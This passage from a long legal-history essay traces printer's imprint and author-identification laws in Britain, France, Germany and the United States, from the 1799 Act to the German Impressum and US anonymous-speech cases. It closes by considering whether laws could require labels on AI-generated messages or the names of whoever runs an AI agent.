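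The 1811 Act also exempted bank notes, bills of lading, receipts, court papers and several other kinds of document. Some of these exemptions covered documents that had come up in the members' own confessions. Henry Smith had mentioned receipts, and Martin had described a merchant in the House who had printed unlawful bills of lading for years.

Several colonial legislatures copied the British formula of £20 a copy with a limit of 25 penalties (Manchester, 1982, *The Newspapers, Printers and Reading Rooms Repeal Act 1869*). New Zealand later replaced it with the single penalty that Martin had originally wanted.

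### Only the law officers may prosecute

Informers kept bringing cases even after their rewards were reduced. In 1839 Parliament passed another Act, in which it complained of "many vexatious proceedings" by common informers, according to *The Law Affecting Printers*. From then on, only the government's senior lawyers, such as the Attorney General, could prosecute a printer over a missing imprint. The Act replaced the £20 penalty with one of up to £5 a copy and let the courts end certain cases that informers had already begun. It also made the duty easier to follow, since a printer now had to put his name on only the first or last leaf of a book and could give his business address instead of his home address.

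Informers could still sue printers over missing customer records until 1846. That year, Duncombe's complaints about the lecture rooms led Parliament to apply the same restriction to the other penalties in the Act of 1799.

The change protected honest printers better than the limit of 1811, because it stopped people from profiting from their mistakes. It also meant that hardly anybody enforced the rule. By the 1880s, according to the handbook, it had become fashionable for printers to leave the imprint off programmes and menus, since they ran no real risk. The handbook said there was no good reason to omit it and that doing so was still illegal.

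Criminals were evading the imprint requirement even before the law was relaxed. In 1860 the House of Lords considered a bill to end the registration of presses and repeal other parts of the Act of 1799. Lord Chelmsford, a former Lord Chancellor, opposed much of the bill. According to Hansard, he said that when he was a barrister, libellers had very commonly hired people to hand out papers without a printer's name. He wanted to keep the power to seize these distributors and make them tell a magistrate who had hired them. The serving Lord Chancellor called the enactments "a dead letter and discreditable to the age", but the Lords voted 36 to 10 to postpone the bill.

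Chelmsford was defending the system, so his evidence of its weakness is more convincing. Sixty years after the Act, the libellers he knew of left out the imprint. The best hope of finding them was to catch somebody holding the papers, much as officials had done in the seventeenth century.

### What survived in 1869

In 1869 Parliament stopped requiring printers to register their presses. According to the Victorian dictionary entry *Laws relating to printers*, they still had to print an imprint and keep a marked copy of each job. The Act of that year was carelessly drafted, since it preserved a clause that gave half of a penalty to the informer although another clause prevented informers from suing.

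It also preserved an 1836 rule for people libelled by a newspaper. They could ask a court to make the newspaper reveal who printed, published or owned it, and the newspaper could not refuse. But nobody could use the answer against the defendant in any other case. Parliament thus let a victim get a name for a particular purpose without exposing the person to everyone else who might want it.

In 1881 Parliament created a public register of newspaper owners and, in exchange, gave them some protection from libel claims. Private people could prosecute those who failed to register. The handbook reports only two such cases by early 1884, neither of which helped anyone find a libeller. In one, the owner of the *Midland Times* prosecuted the printer and publisher of the *Rugby Christian Observer*, which had already closed, and the magistrates fined the defendant a shilling. In the other, magistrates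 at Maidstone decided they had no jurisdiction.

Prosecutions over the older imprint duty were also rare. Manchester describes one in 1910, when John Heywood Ltd had to pay £65 15s over obscene books that lacked an imprint. The authorities were trying to have the books destroyed under the obscenity law, and the missing imprint gave them an additional charge. In 1925 a court confirmed that an imprint case was void unless the prosecutor brought it in the name of a law officer. The Attorney General could also decline to act, as he did in 1959 over *The Economist*.

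### Customers who kept the work and refused to pay

Although informers had gone, a customer could still profit from a missing imprint. Courts will not enforce a contract for illegal work, so if a printer left out a required imprint, the customer could take delivery and refuse to pay.

According to Hansard, Christopher Chataway told the Commons in December 1960 about a Bournemouth printer who had supplied travel brochures worth some £800 about four years earlier. The customer had asked him to leave off the imprint, then used its absence as a reason not to pay. The printer hoped to rely on an exemption for certain papers about the sale of goods, but two leading barristers advised that it did not cover services, which include holidays.

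I. J. Pitman, an MP with an interest in a printing firm, complained that the law put an honest printer "at the mercy of a shark". In the Lords the following June, Lord Silkin, a solicitor, said that if he had ever had to contest a printer's bill, he might have checked for the imprint himself (Hansard). Nobody gave a total for these losses, and one MP thought such cases were rare. But £800 was more than twelve times what John Heywood Ltd had to pay in 1910, before adjusting for inflation, and the customer could withhold it without the Attorney General's permission.

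The law required the printer's name on letterheads, labels, menus and paper bags, but printers often left it out because their customers wanted a clean design. Chataway pointed out that a housewife carrying a printed shopping bag could be displaying an illegal document. The Act of 1799 had allowed anyone to seize a person who did this and hand them over to a constable.

### The case for keeping the imprint in 1960

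Chataway's bill proposed to exempt this kind of work but keep the duty for anything that carried a real message. W. A. Wilkins, a Labour MP who spoke for the printing unions, worried about relaxing the rule too far. He had in his pocket a leaflet from the north of England, issued during the 1955 general election, that his party regarded as scurrilous. The man responsible had published and printed it himself, and he had put his imprint on it, so "We knew the source of it", Wilkins told the House.

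This is the clearest example in these debates of an imprint leading people to the source of something objectionable. It worked because the man signed. He may have believed the leaflet was lawful, or been happy for people to know it was his. Wilkins did not say what Labour did with the information. He also complained about people who left unsigned papers on café tables and bus seats, whom the party could not identify. Pitman replied that nothing the House did would stop illegal acts, and that the bill was meant to help printers who obeyed the law.

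The unions also liked the imprint because it helped them watch competitors in the trade, although the rule had been introduced to catch revolutionaries. Wilkins explained that it helped them in their own business, and he complained about one-man shops that printed chemists' labels on a small press in a back room.

Dennis Vosper, the Home Office minister, supported the bill but did not want to abolish the imprint. He admitted he did not "exactly know" why Parliament had kept it in 1869. His department had records of at least five prosecutions since 1954, one of them over fake programmes for English football's Cup Final. In June 1961 Lord Hastings gave the Lords the same figure and said the law was useful against objectionable material when no other civil or criminal action was possible.

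The government made little use of the offence, with five cases in about six years, even though the duty applied to most of the country's printing. The number of cases doesn't measure how many libels the rule deterred, or how many people traced a printer through an imprint without going to court. The Cup Final case suggests that prosecutors valued the offence as a fallback when they disapproved of something and had no better charge.

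### What the 1961 Act changed, and what remains

The bill became law in 1961. As Lord Ebbisham and Lord Hastings explained it to the Lords, a printer no longer needed to put an imprint on a paper unless its words conveyed a message. Greetings, invitations and other conventional messages were exempt. Pictures needed no imprint if they showed only a geometrical or floral design or a registered trade mark. Printers did not have to keep copies of exempt work. Older exemptions that had covered only letterpress (printing from raised type) now covered every printing process. Chataway had told the Commons that the exemption for selling goods would extend to services.

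The drafters had considered listing the exempt articles but decided against it because a list would soon be out of date, and because somebody could print an objectionable message on an exempt article such as wrapping paper. They defined the exemption by content instead, which solved both problems but left printers to judge what counted as a message. Charles Doughty, an MP and lawyer, told the Commons that printers would "be in greater darkness afterwards than they were before".

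The main duty is still law. Under the current text of the *Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms Repeal Act 1869*, anyone who prints a paper or book for publication must put their name and usual address on it, unless an exemption applies. Distributing a copy without these details is also an offence. The maximum fine for each copy is level 1, the lowest on the standard scale for minor offences. There is no longer a limit of 25 penalties, although Manchester thought in 1982 that the general limit on magistrates' fines, then £1,000, would presumably apply.

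Printers who work for payment must still keep a copy of each paper they print for six months, marked with the customer's name and address, and show it to a magistrate on request. A prosecution must begin within three months of the offence. In England it must be brought in the name of the Attorney General, so a person who finds a leaflet without the printer's name can report it but can't prosecute the printer.

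## France and Germany: responsible editors and the people paid to take the blame

The British Act of 1799 held the printer responsible and left officials to trace the customer through the printer. France, and later the German states, required every newspaper to name a person responsible for its contents. In theory, this spared prosecutors from having to trace the people who chose the words. But a newspaper could pay someone to be named, and that person went to prison while the real editors kept working.

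### The manager who answered for a newspaper

Otto Gerland, in *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs* (1889), traces the idea to a French law of 18 July 1828. French newspapers often belonged to companies with several owners. The law required these owners to appoint one or more responsible managers (*gérants responsables*) and give the authorities the managers' names. A manager also had to sign a copy of every issue for the authorities to keep.

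Gerland thought this was a clever replacement for the censor. The government could no longer have officials read newspapers before publication, so it gave the work to someone inside the newspaper and threatened to punish them if they did it badly. Stoeber (2026), in *Deutsche Pressegeschichte*, similarly calls the German equivalent an "inner censor". The threat could work only if the manager could stop an article, so the 1828 law required managers to supervise and direct the editing themselves. Each also had to own a share in the business and put up at least a quarter of its security deposit, which the state held in case the newspaper had to pay a fine.

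These conditions were hard to verify. Owners could lend a man the money, and no official was in the newsroom to see who chose the articles. According to Gerland, who calls the manager a scapegoat, the French rule made him liable even if he had been ill or away when the article appeared, or was a straw man who couldn't have recognised that it was criminal. Since courts did not ask whether the manager had really run the newspaper, prosecutors could easily convict him, and owners had good reason to appoint somebody they could spare.

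### A signature under every article

The law of 16 July 1850, printed in the official *Bulletin des lois* (1850), extended identification beyond the manager to the writer. Article 3, known as the Tinguy amendment after the deputy who proposed it, required authors to sign any newspaper article that discussed politics, philosophy or religion. Article 4 applied the same rule to articles of any length, even in non-political papers, that discussed the acts or opinions of citizens or the interests of individuals or groups. Newspapers had two months to comply.

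The French law punished a false signature much more heavily than a missing one. A missing signature carried a fine of 500 francs for the first offence and 1,000 after that. A false one carried a fine of 1,000 francs and six months in prison, and the penalty applied to the false signer, the article's author and the newspaper's responsible publisher. The rule outlived the republic that passed it. Under Napoleon III, a court at Niort heard a case about a column of local news in which several items shared one signature, although the rule was mainly about political polemics.

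Supporters of signatures argued that newspapers lent their authority to anonymous writers. Readers who knew that an attack on a minister came from a disappointed office-seeker could discount it, and the victim of a personal attack would know whom to blame. Article 4 suggests that the second point mattered to the majority, since it covered remarks about private citizens in nonpolitical papers.

Karl Marx attacked the rule that same year in *The Class Struggles in France*. He argued that an unsigned newspaper had seemed to express public opinion as a whole. Once every article was signed, the newspaper became a collection of pieces by more or less well-known individuals, and each piece carried only as much weight as its author's name. Marx was not neutral, but the rule's supporters agreed with him about this effect and differed over whether a newspaper should have a collective voice stronger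 than those of its writers. Unknown writers with good arguments had the most to lose, because they could no longer rely on the newspaper's reputation.

The 1850 law also made it harder for owners to hide behind a manager. A political newspaper in the Paris area that appeared more than three times a week had to deposit 24,000 francs with the treasury. In most provincial towns the figure was 3,600 francs or less. After a conviction for a press offence, the manager had three days to pay the fine, or to lodge the money if he appealed. If he could not show a receipt by the fourth day, the newspaper had to stop publishing. A hired manager could serve a prison sentence in the owners' place, but the owners lost their business if nobody produced the money.

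This was probably a better way to reach the people in control than asking who directed the editing, because it worked no matter who they were. It also prevented anyone without a large sum of money from lawfully starting a political daily in Paris. The law treated wealth as evidence of responsibility, so it kept out poor publishers as well as irresponsible ones.

### The order of blame in 1881

The *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la Liberté de la Presse* abolished the deposit and the need for permission to publish, and did not require authors to sign. But it kept the printer's imprint. Article 2 required the printer's name and address on everything printed for the public except minor jobbing work. The fine was only 5 to 15 francs, but a printer who repeated the offence within twelve months could go to prison.

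A newspaper also had to have a manager and print his name at the bottom of every copy. Before the first issue, the manager had to give the public prosecutor a signed declaration with the newspaper's title, his own name and home address, and the name of the printing works. He had five days to report any change. If an issue appeared without the manager's name, the printer paid a fine of 16 to 100 francs. The printer therefore had a reason to check that a name was there, but not to check whether that person was in charge of the newspaper.

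Article 42 set the order in which people could be prosecuted as the main offender for a criminal publication: managers or publishers, then the author, then the printer, and finally sellers, distributors and bill-posters. Each group was liable only if there was nobody to prosecute in the groups before it. If a newspaper defamed a mayor, the prosecutor would charge its manager as the main offender and the author, if known, as an accomplice. If an unsigned handbill defamed the mayor and nobody could find its publisher or author, the prosecutor would charge the printer. Defoe's scheme of 1704 had relied on a similar order.

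The arrangement protected printers whose customers could be traced. A printer could not normally be treated as an accomplice merely for printing an article, except in cases of incitement to riotous gatherings. But everyone below the manager in the French order of blame had a strong reason to want a manager in place and hardly any reason to care whether he had authority.

The 1881 law also dropped the tests of 1828. Under Article 6, the manager had to be an adult French citizen with full civil rights whom no court had deprived of his civic rights, but he did not have to own or edit anything. Instead, Article 44 made the newspaper's owners responsible for any damages a court awarded to a victim. The criminal penalty could still fall on a manager in name only, but the owners could not use him to avoid paying the person they had harmed.

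### Germany's responsible editor

German officials had long wanted authors' names. Gerland reports that imperial law began requiring the author's name as well as the printer's in 1548. Officials could arrest people who sold or bought an illegal book and question them, under torture if necessary, about where they had got it, until they reached the author. When later governments gave up torture, they made each person in the chain either name the person before them or take the punishment. Belgium put a version of this in its constitution of 1831. Only one person could be held responsible for a press offence, so anyone else involved could escape by naming the person before them, however guilty they were themselves.

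Baden adopted the French idea of a responsible person in 1831, Prussia in 1843 and Saxony in 1844. The new German Empire combined these traditions in the *Imperial Press Law (May 7, 1874)*. Article 6 required printed matter to carry the names and addresses of the printer and the publisher, or of the printer and the author or editor if the latter sold the work themselves. Business cards, price tags, forms and simple ballot papers were exempt. Under Article 7, a newspaper or magazine that appeared at least monthly also had to name its responsible editor (*verantwortlicher Redakteur*) in every issue. It could name several, but only if readers could tell which part each had edited.

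The responsible editor had to live in Germany, have civil rights and be legally able to manage their own affairs. Unlike a French newspaper, a German one did not have to register the editor's name in advance, and it could change the name with every issue. Leaving the name out carried a fine of up to 150 marks or a short period of detention. Knowingly giving false details carried a fine of up to 1,000 marks or six months in prison, and a publisher who knowingly let someone be wrongly named as editor faced the same penalty. The police could also seize an issue without a judge's order if it lacked the required names.

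Article 20 presumed that the responsible editor had committed any offence in the newspaper, unless special circumstances ruled this out. Article 21 added a lesser offence of negligence, punishable by up to one year in prison, which could apply to the editor, publisher, printer and distributor. Each could avoid it by proving that they had taken proper care, or by showing, before the first judgment, that the author or someone earlier in that list was within reach of a German court. A publisher therefore benefited from having a responsible editor who lived nearby and was easy to find.

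### Editors hired to sit in prison

Germans called a nominal signatory of this kind a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", a pun on *sitzen*, which means both to sit and to serve time in prison. According to Stoeber, newspapers of the Catholic Centre Party hired such editors during the *Kulturkampf*, Bismarck's campaign against the power of the Catholic Church in the 1870s. They held the title of responsible editor without doing the job, and they served the sentence when a court convicted the newspaper's editor of an offence such as insulting somebody. Stoeber does not say how many there were, so it is hard to tell how many of the editors in German prisons had done any editing.

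Gerland explains that the 1874 law did not require the responsible editor to have edited the newspaper, only to have agreed to take responsibility and be named in print. He compares them to someone who guarantees a debt. A sensible guarantor checks whether the debtor can pay, but one who doesn't is still liable. On this reading, the ban on wrongly naming an editor made it a crime to name someone without their consent or someone with no mental capacity for the role, but not to name a willing employee who had no say over the articles.

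The Reichsgericht, the Empire's highest court, allowed few excuses. An editor could escape conviction if he had been too ill to do any editing, if a typesetter had altered the text without his knowledge, or if no outsider could have recognised the insult. He could not excuse himself by saying that he had chosen to be away, or that he had left part of the newspaper to colleagues who were not named as responsible. Nor could he plead that he didn't understand the article, or even that he couldn't read the language it was written in. The court thought the law had created the liability for exactly such cases.

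A Magdeburg case shows how much could depend on being named as responsible editor. In January 1899, the Hawke's Bay Herald's *An Editor's Fate* reported from Berlin that the editor of a socialist newspaper in Magdeburg had received four years in prison for publishing a skit that the court interpreted as an insult to the Kaiser's second son. The maximum for negligence was one year, so the court must have punished him as a perpetrator. Under Article 20, the prosecution could rely on his position as responsible editor without proving that he had written the skit. He then had to show that exceptional circumstances had prevented him from doing his job. The report does not identify the skit's author. The editor may have written it himself, approved a colleague's joke, or only lent the newspaper his name, and the law would have treated him in much the same way in each case.

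Naming an editor also didn't stop officials from looking for the writer. When they pursued the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal daily, they questioned its staff, including the man who stoked the engine. A court could imprison the editor for publishing an article, imprison his colleagues for refusing to say who wrote it, and then try the author as well. Even some pro-government newspapers wanted to stop courts from forcing people to testify in this way. The duty to name an editor was supposed to give the state somebody to punish when it couldn't find the author, but for the *Frankfurter Zeitung* it became an additional penalty.

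Hired editors may have protected some free expression, since a newspaper's best writers could keep working while someone else served the sentence. But only newspapers that could afford a substitute had this protection, and the substitute went to prison for words they had not chosen.

### Should an editor be able to say he hadn't read it?

German lawyers argued about whether this liability was just. Richard Loening, a law professor at Jena, wrote that it violated the basic principles of criminal law, which normally punishes people for what they themselves do or fail to do. He thought the courts had read more into the 1874 law than the Reichstag intended and had set the law back almost forty years.

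Gerland defended the courts on practical grounds. He wrote that editors often claimed not to have read an offending article, and that some deliberately left a risky article unread so that the claim would be true. If ignorance were a defence, the careful editor would be worse off than the careless one. Friedrich von Schwarze, the Saxon chief prosecutor and one of the law's main architects, had told the Reichstag that such excuses would make a mockery of the law and the public. Critics replied that nobody could read every word of a large newspaper. Gerland proposed naming several editors, each responsible for one part, as Article 7 allowed.

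Gerland is right that strict liability gives editors who really run a newspaper a reason to read articles before they appear. But his argument assumes that the named person decides what to print. If the editor is a hired substitute, the threat of prison falls on somebody who can't control what is printed, and the person in charge has nothing to fear. Strict liability also made the substitute more useful to the newspaper, because a court that didn't ask what he knew would probably not find out who was in charge.

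### Making the name follow the power

Lawmakers tried several ways to stop newspapers from using money to avoid punishment. The German law of 1874 and the French law of 1881 both banned public appeals for money to pay a convicted person's fine. The bans made it harder for readers to share the cost, but an owner could still quietly pay the fine or the wages of a man in prison. Germany's residence rule kept the named person within reach of the courts but did not ensure that they had any authority, so someone hired to take the blame could meet it as easily as a real editor.

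A century later, French legislators turned their attention to newspaper owners. A Sénat report on a press bill of 1983–84 lists an article banning the use of a *prête-nom*, a person who lends their name to somebody else. The article is one of several measures on the transparency of ownership, including rules on registered shares and on telling readers when a newspaper changes owners.

France has also taken the choice of signatory away from the newspaper. Article 6 of the 1881 law now automatically makes an individual who owns the publishing business, or holds a majority of its shares or votes, the "publication director", the modern successor to the manager. If there is no such individual, the role goes to the company's legal representative. A director with parliamentary immunity must appoint a co-director who doesn't have it. A company can still install an obedient legal representative, but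 that person has real powers over the business, which an employee hired to go to prison never had. This rule is stronger than the 1828 one because a court can check from documents who owns or represents a company, without reconstructing who gave orders in a newsroom.

### The Impressum and automated accounts

The 1874 law expired in West Germany in 1966, after the federal states had passed their own press laws, but German law still takes the same approach to websites. The required statement is called an *Impressum*. Section 5 of Germany's 2024 Digital Services Act (*Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz*), which continues an older duty, requires commercial websites to give the provider's name, address and email address. The maximum fine is €50,000. The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the federal states in effect since November 2020, requires a name and address even on non-commercial sites,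 unless they serve only personal or family purposes.

The treaty sets further requirements for journalistic websites, which must name a responsible person and, if there are several, show which part of the site each one answers for. That person must live in Germany, have full legal capacity, be open to criminal prosecution without restriction, and not have been stripped of the right to hold public office by a court. These are recognisably the tests of 1874, and they still don't establish that the person controls the site. A blogger who works from home may also have to show a home address to every reader, including hostile ones, a problem that a newspaper with an office did not face.

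Business rivals have done much of the enforcement. A competitor who noticed a missing or incomplete Impressum could send a formal warning letter and demand that the website's owner pay the lawyer's bill. Lawyers could send these letters in bulk because anyone with a browser can see that a detail is missing. In 2020 the German parliament passed a law against abusive warnings. Competitors can no longer recover these costs for breaches of online information duties, but they can still complain and go to court. Britain had curbed its common informers in much the same way.

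Section 18 of the treaty also covers social network accounts that look as though they belong to human users but use a computer program to create and send posts. Each post must carry a clearly legible notice saying that it is automated, even if a person wrote the text beforehand and the program only chose when to send it. Social networks must ensure that such accounts are labelled, which makes them responsible for enforcing other people's disclosures, rather like the French printer who paid the fine when the manager's name was missing.

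This duty is much harder to enforce than the Impressum. A competitor can see at once that a website has no address, but an unlabelled bot looks like a person, so someone has to show that it is automated before anyone can object to the missing label. An operator who wants to mislead people has little reason to add the notice, and the notice does not have to name the operator.

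## The United States: when the Constitution protects unsigned speech

American legislatures have less freedom to require names on publications than British, French and German legislatures had. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and since 1960 the Supreme Court has held that this protects some unsigned publications. The Court has struck down requirements to give a name on handbills or when collecting signatures in the street, but has accepted them for newspapers that want cheap postage and for election advertising. Courts will apply the reasoning in these cases to any American law that requires people to label AI content or name whoever is behind it.

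### A boycott handbill in Los Angeles

In 1932 Los Angeles banned distributing any handbill "in any place under any circumstances" unless it carried the name and address of whoever had written or produced it and of whoever was having it distributed. A handbill that named a fictitious person or club also had to give the true names of the people behind that name. The local Chamber of Commerce had complained about misleading advertisements that named no sponsor.

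The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Talley v. California* (1960). Manuel Talley had handed out handbills urging a boycott of certain merchants for selling products from manufacturers that discriminated against Black, Mexican and Asian workers. The handbills gave a group's name, National Consumers Mobilization, with a post office box and telephone number, but no person's name. A municipal court fined him $10. The police had found him without a name on the handbill, and anyone with a complaint about the boycott could have called the number.

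Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, declared the whole ordinance void. He argued that persecuted groups had sometimes been able to criticise oppressive laws "either anonymously or not at all". Many of his examples came from England, where the authorities whipped, pilloried and fined John Lilburne for refusing to answer questions about the secret distribution of books. Courts there also sentenced two Puritan ministers, John Penry and John Udall, to death over illegal books. Black also cited the colonists who hid their authorship from English-controlled courts, and the *Federalist Papers*, essays in favour of adopting the US Constitution that were published under an invented name.

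The English examples don't quite fit, because the government punished Lilburne and Penry for what they published, while Los Angeles did not propose to punish anyone for urging a boycott. But Black also cited two recent cases in which the Court had refused to let Alabama and the city of Little Rock, Arkansas, force the disclosure of who belonged to the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation. Membership was lawful, and the members had to fear employers and neighbours as well as officials. The organiser of a boycott over racial discrimination could reasonably have feared the same people.

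The city said that its ordinance helped to identify those responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel. Black replied that it applied to every handbill, honest or not, and he left open whether a rule limited to those evils would be lawful. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result, saying that the city would have needed to show more about its actual experience with objectionable handbills. Its attorney had found only a "meager record" from the early 1930s. Ministers in the British debates of 1811 had similarly little evidence to offer.

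Justice Tom Clark dissented with two colleagues. "The Constitution says nothing about freedom of anonymous speech," he wrote. He argued that Talley had offered no proof that signing would harm him, and that a person who speaks from a platform can't hide his identity either. Clark also noted that thirty-six states banned anonymous election literature. The majority did not discuss those laws, and none of them reached the Court for another thirty-five years.

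### Margaret McIntyre's leaflets

On 27 April 1988, outside a school meeting in Westerville, Ohio, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax. She had written them on her home computer and paid a printer for extra copies. Some carried her name, while others were signed only "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS". A school official who supported the tax told her that unsigned leaflets broke Ohio's election law, but she came back the next evening with more.

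Voters rejected the tax twice and approved it the third time. Five months later, the same official reported her to the Ohio Elections Commission, which fined her $100. Nobody suggested anything in the leaflets was false. An opponent had used the missing name to get her punished, much as people with a grudge against the Hull bookseller had used the British Act of 1799.

McIntyre died while the case was in the courts, and her executor continued it. Ohio's supreme court upheld the fine because it considered the rule a reasonable and minor burden. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in her favor. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the Ohio court's test was too lenient because the law applied only to writing meant to influence voters, and so regulated political speech according to its content. He therefore applied "exacting scrutiny", which required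 the state to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to an overriding interest.

Ohio claimed an interest in informing voters. Stevens answered that an author's name is part of a document's content, and that authors may decide what to leave out. He added that the name and address of a private citizen mean little to a reader who has never heard of her. The second point is persuasive for a leaflet from a stranger, but much less so for one from a mining company or a political party.

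Ohio also wanted to prevent fraud and libel, an interest Stevens took more seriously. But Ohio already banned false campaign statements directly, and its name rule also covered accurate leaflets, leaflets about ballot questions, which could not libel a candidate, and leaflets handed out months before a vote. Stevens noted that leaving off a name did not necessarily protect the author, since officials had found McIntyre anyway. Printers had been using false imprints for centuries, and he asked why the state would find it easier to enforce its ban on falsehoods against people who used false names than against people who used none.

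Stevens accepted that a state's interest in enforcing its laws might justify "a more limited identification requirement", but he didn't describe one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote separately to stress that the state might still be allowed to require speakers to identify themselves in "other, larger circumstances".

### Two readings of 1787

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that McIntyre should win but thought the majority should have asked instead whether Americans at the time of the First Amendment understood press freedom to include anonymity. He began with John Peter Zenger, a New York printer who refused to say who had written attacks on the colonial governor. The governor's council prosecuted Zenger instead, and in 1735 a jury refused to convict him. Thomas also cited a 1779 dispute in the Continental Congress, where a member wanted to question a newspaper's printer about who wrote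 an article accusing members of fraud. Others objected that this would violate the liberty of the press, and Congress dropped the matter.

Thomas relied most on a dispute over unsigned articles about the proposed Constitution. In October 1787 Benjamin Russell, editor of the *Massachusetts Centinel*, announced that he would not publish articles against it unless the writers left their names with him, to be "handed to the publick, if required". Opponents of the Constitution in several states protested that this would destroy press freedom. Russell appears to have backed down, and another newspaper that had adopted his policy refused to release its writers' names. Thomas concluded that both sides believed in a right to publish without giving a name.

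Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, quickly dismissed much of this evidence. Russell was a private editor, so his policy was not a government restriction. It also applied to only one side, which gave even people who had nothing against signatures a good reason to object. Zenger's case was mainly about whether the state could punish criticism at all. Thomas himself conceded that there is no surviving record of the Congress that drafted the First Amendment discussing anonymous political writing.

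Scalia is right that the quarrel is weak evidence about what a government may do. It is still interesting because Russell wanted only to keep a record of writers' names and release it on demand, not to have them sign their articles in print, and his critics found even this alarming.

Scalia relied on long practice. Massachusetts had required names on election literature since 1890, and by 1995 every state except California had a similar law. He argued that people who must sign are less likely to lie, and that officials can spot a missing name much faster than they can prove a falsehood. He also feared that campaigners would circulate tasteless attacks on their own candidate so that voters would blame the other side. He thought anyone who could show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals should be entitled to an exemption, as minor parties already were from some disclosure rules.

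British experience supports his point about detection, but the people who were easiest to detect had often done nothing else wrong. The exemption would help an organisation with a lawyer and a history of harassment, but it would have been little use to a parent with leaflets for a meeting the next evening. She would first have had to predict what her neighbours might do and then prove it to an official.

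### Newspapers, advertisements and name badges

One precedent Scalia cited was *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913). Congress had required newspapers that used second-class mail, a subsidized rate for periodicals, to file and publish the names and addresses of their editors, publishers, business managers and owners. The Court upheld the rule as a condition of receiving the subsidy. Newspapers could still print unsigned articles, because the rule covered the people who ran the business rather than the author of each article. Scalia thought the majority's reasoning in *McIntyre* put this law in doubt, though the majority never said so.

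The main modern decision is *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). It is best known for freeing companies and unions to spend money on election messages, but eight of the nine justices also upheld the rules on identifying who pays for those messages. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to advertise its film criticizing Hillary Clinton, who was running for president. Federal law required such television advertisements to state who was responsible for the content and to show the sponsor's name and address or website. The eight justices accepted that this gave voters useful information and made clear that no candidate had paid for the advertisement.

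The Court again called its test "exacting scrutiny", but this version was milder, requiring the government to show only a "substantial relation" between the rule and a sufficiently important interest. The facts also differed. McIntyre was one person handing out leaflets, while a group that buys television time close to an election is spending money to reach large numbers of people, and voters may reasonably suspect that a candidate is behind it.

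Thomas was the only justice to dissent on this point. He had already opposed election disclosure rules in 2003, citing his own opinion in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on that case. In 2010 he pointed out that opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage had used public donation records to find and harass its supporters.

Between these two decisions, the Court ruled on how and when a speaker has to give a name. Colorado required people who collected signatures for ballot proposals to wear a name badge and to submit an affidavit (a sworn statement) with their name and address when they handed in the signatures. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Court struck down the badge requirement. A collector has to approach strangers and argue with some of them, and the badge gave an angry stranger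 the collector's name while the stranger was still angry. The affidavit put the same name on public record, but only later and in a government office. The lower courts had upheld the affidavit requirement, and the justices cited it as a reason Colorado didn't need the badge, since officials could already trace a collector who broke the law.

This is the nearest American precedent for choosing between printing a name on an agent's messages and keeping it in a registry. It favours the registry, but a later case shows that a registry can be unlawful too. California used to require charities to give its attorney general a confidential list of their major donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down the requirement, six votes to three. The state had hardly ever used the lists to begin an investigation, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential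 filings on its website. A state that wants a list of everyone who runs an AI agent should therefore expect judges to ask how often investigators would consult it, and whether they could get the names another way when needed.

### Requiring a speaker to state a fact

A name rule is one kind of compelled speech, which is speech the law requires from someone who would rather say nothing. The Court's best-known decisions on the subject protect people from having to express a belief. In 1943, for example, it ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it extended the protection to facts. North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to the charities. The Court held that the state could not make fundraisers include this figure in their appeals,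 even though it was accurate.

Advertising gets less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without explaining that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the explanation. A state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it offers, if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. In 2018 the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a required notice about abortion services in clinics that opposed abortion, because the subject was controversial.

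Much of the argument over new technology laws is about which side of this line they fall on. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) argues that compulsory warnings about the dangers of social media are probably unconstitutional because they make platforms repeat the state's subjective opinion. California says the opposite about its law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a district court to block that law, and the court refused. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the appeals court to agree with that decision.

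If a legislature required every message written by an AI system to carry the words "this is AI-generated", the rule would probably be constitutional as applied to a shop's sales agent. The statement is short and factual, and a customer may care whether a person has read their complaint. The Court also said in a footnote in *Riley* that a state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, which is a similar fact about who is speaking.

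The rule becomes harder to defend as it extends beyond commercial speech. If a campaigner drafts an essay and has software rewrite half of it, the label "AI-generated" is partly false, and readers may take it to mean that nobody stands behind the argument. The essay is political speech, so a court would be unlikely to apply the lenient test for advertising. The state would have to explain what harm an unlabelled but honest essay does.

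The rule could instead require "this was sent by Jane Smith". Little changes if Smith owns the shop, but she might be a tenant who has an agent email everyone in her building about the landlord's failure to fix the heating. The required sentence is as short, factual and undisputed as the first one, but that doesn't help her, because she fears the landlord learning that she sent the email. An AI label would tell readers about the tool she used without identifying her, while her name would expose her to eviction. She is in much the same position as McIntyre, who also wrote her text on a home computer.

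A rule that named only the companies involved would be easier to defend. In 1978 the Court remarked that states might require identification of the source of corporate advertising, and in 1995 Stevens distinguished that remark from McIntyre's case. A message could carry the name of the firm that runs the agent without naming the customer who uses it. But when Smith runs the agent herself, she is both operator and user, so a rule meant to name a business would name her.

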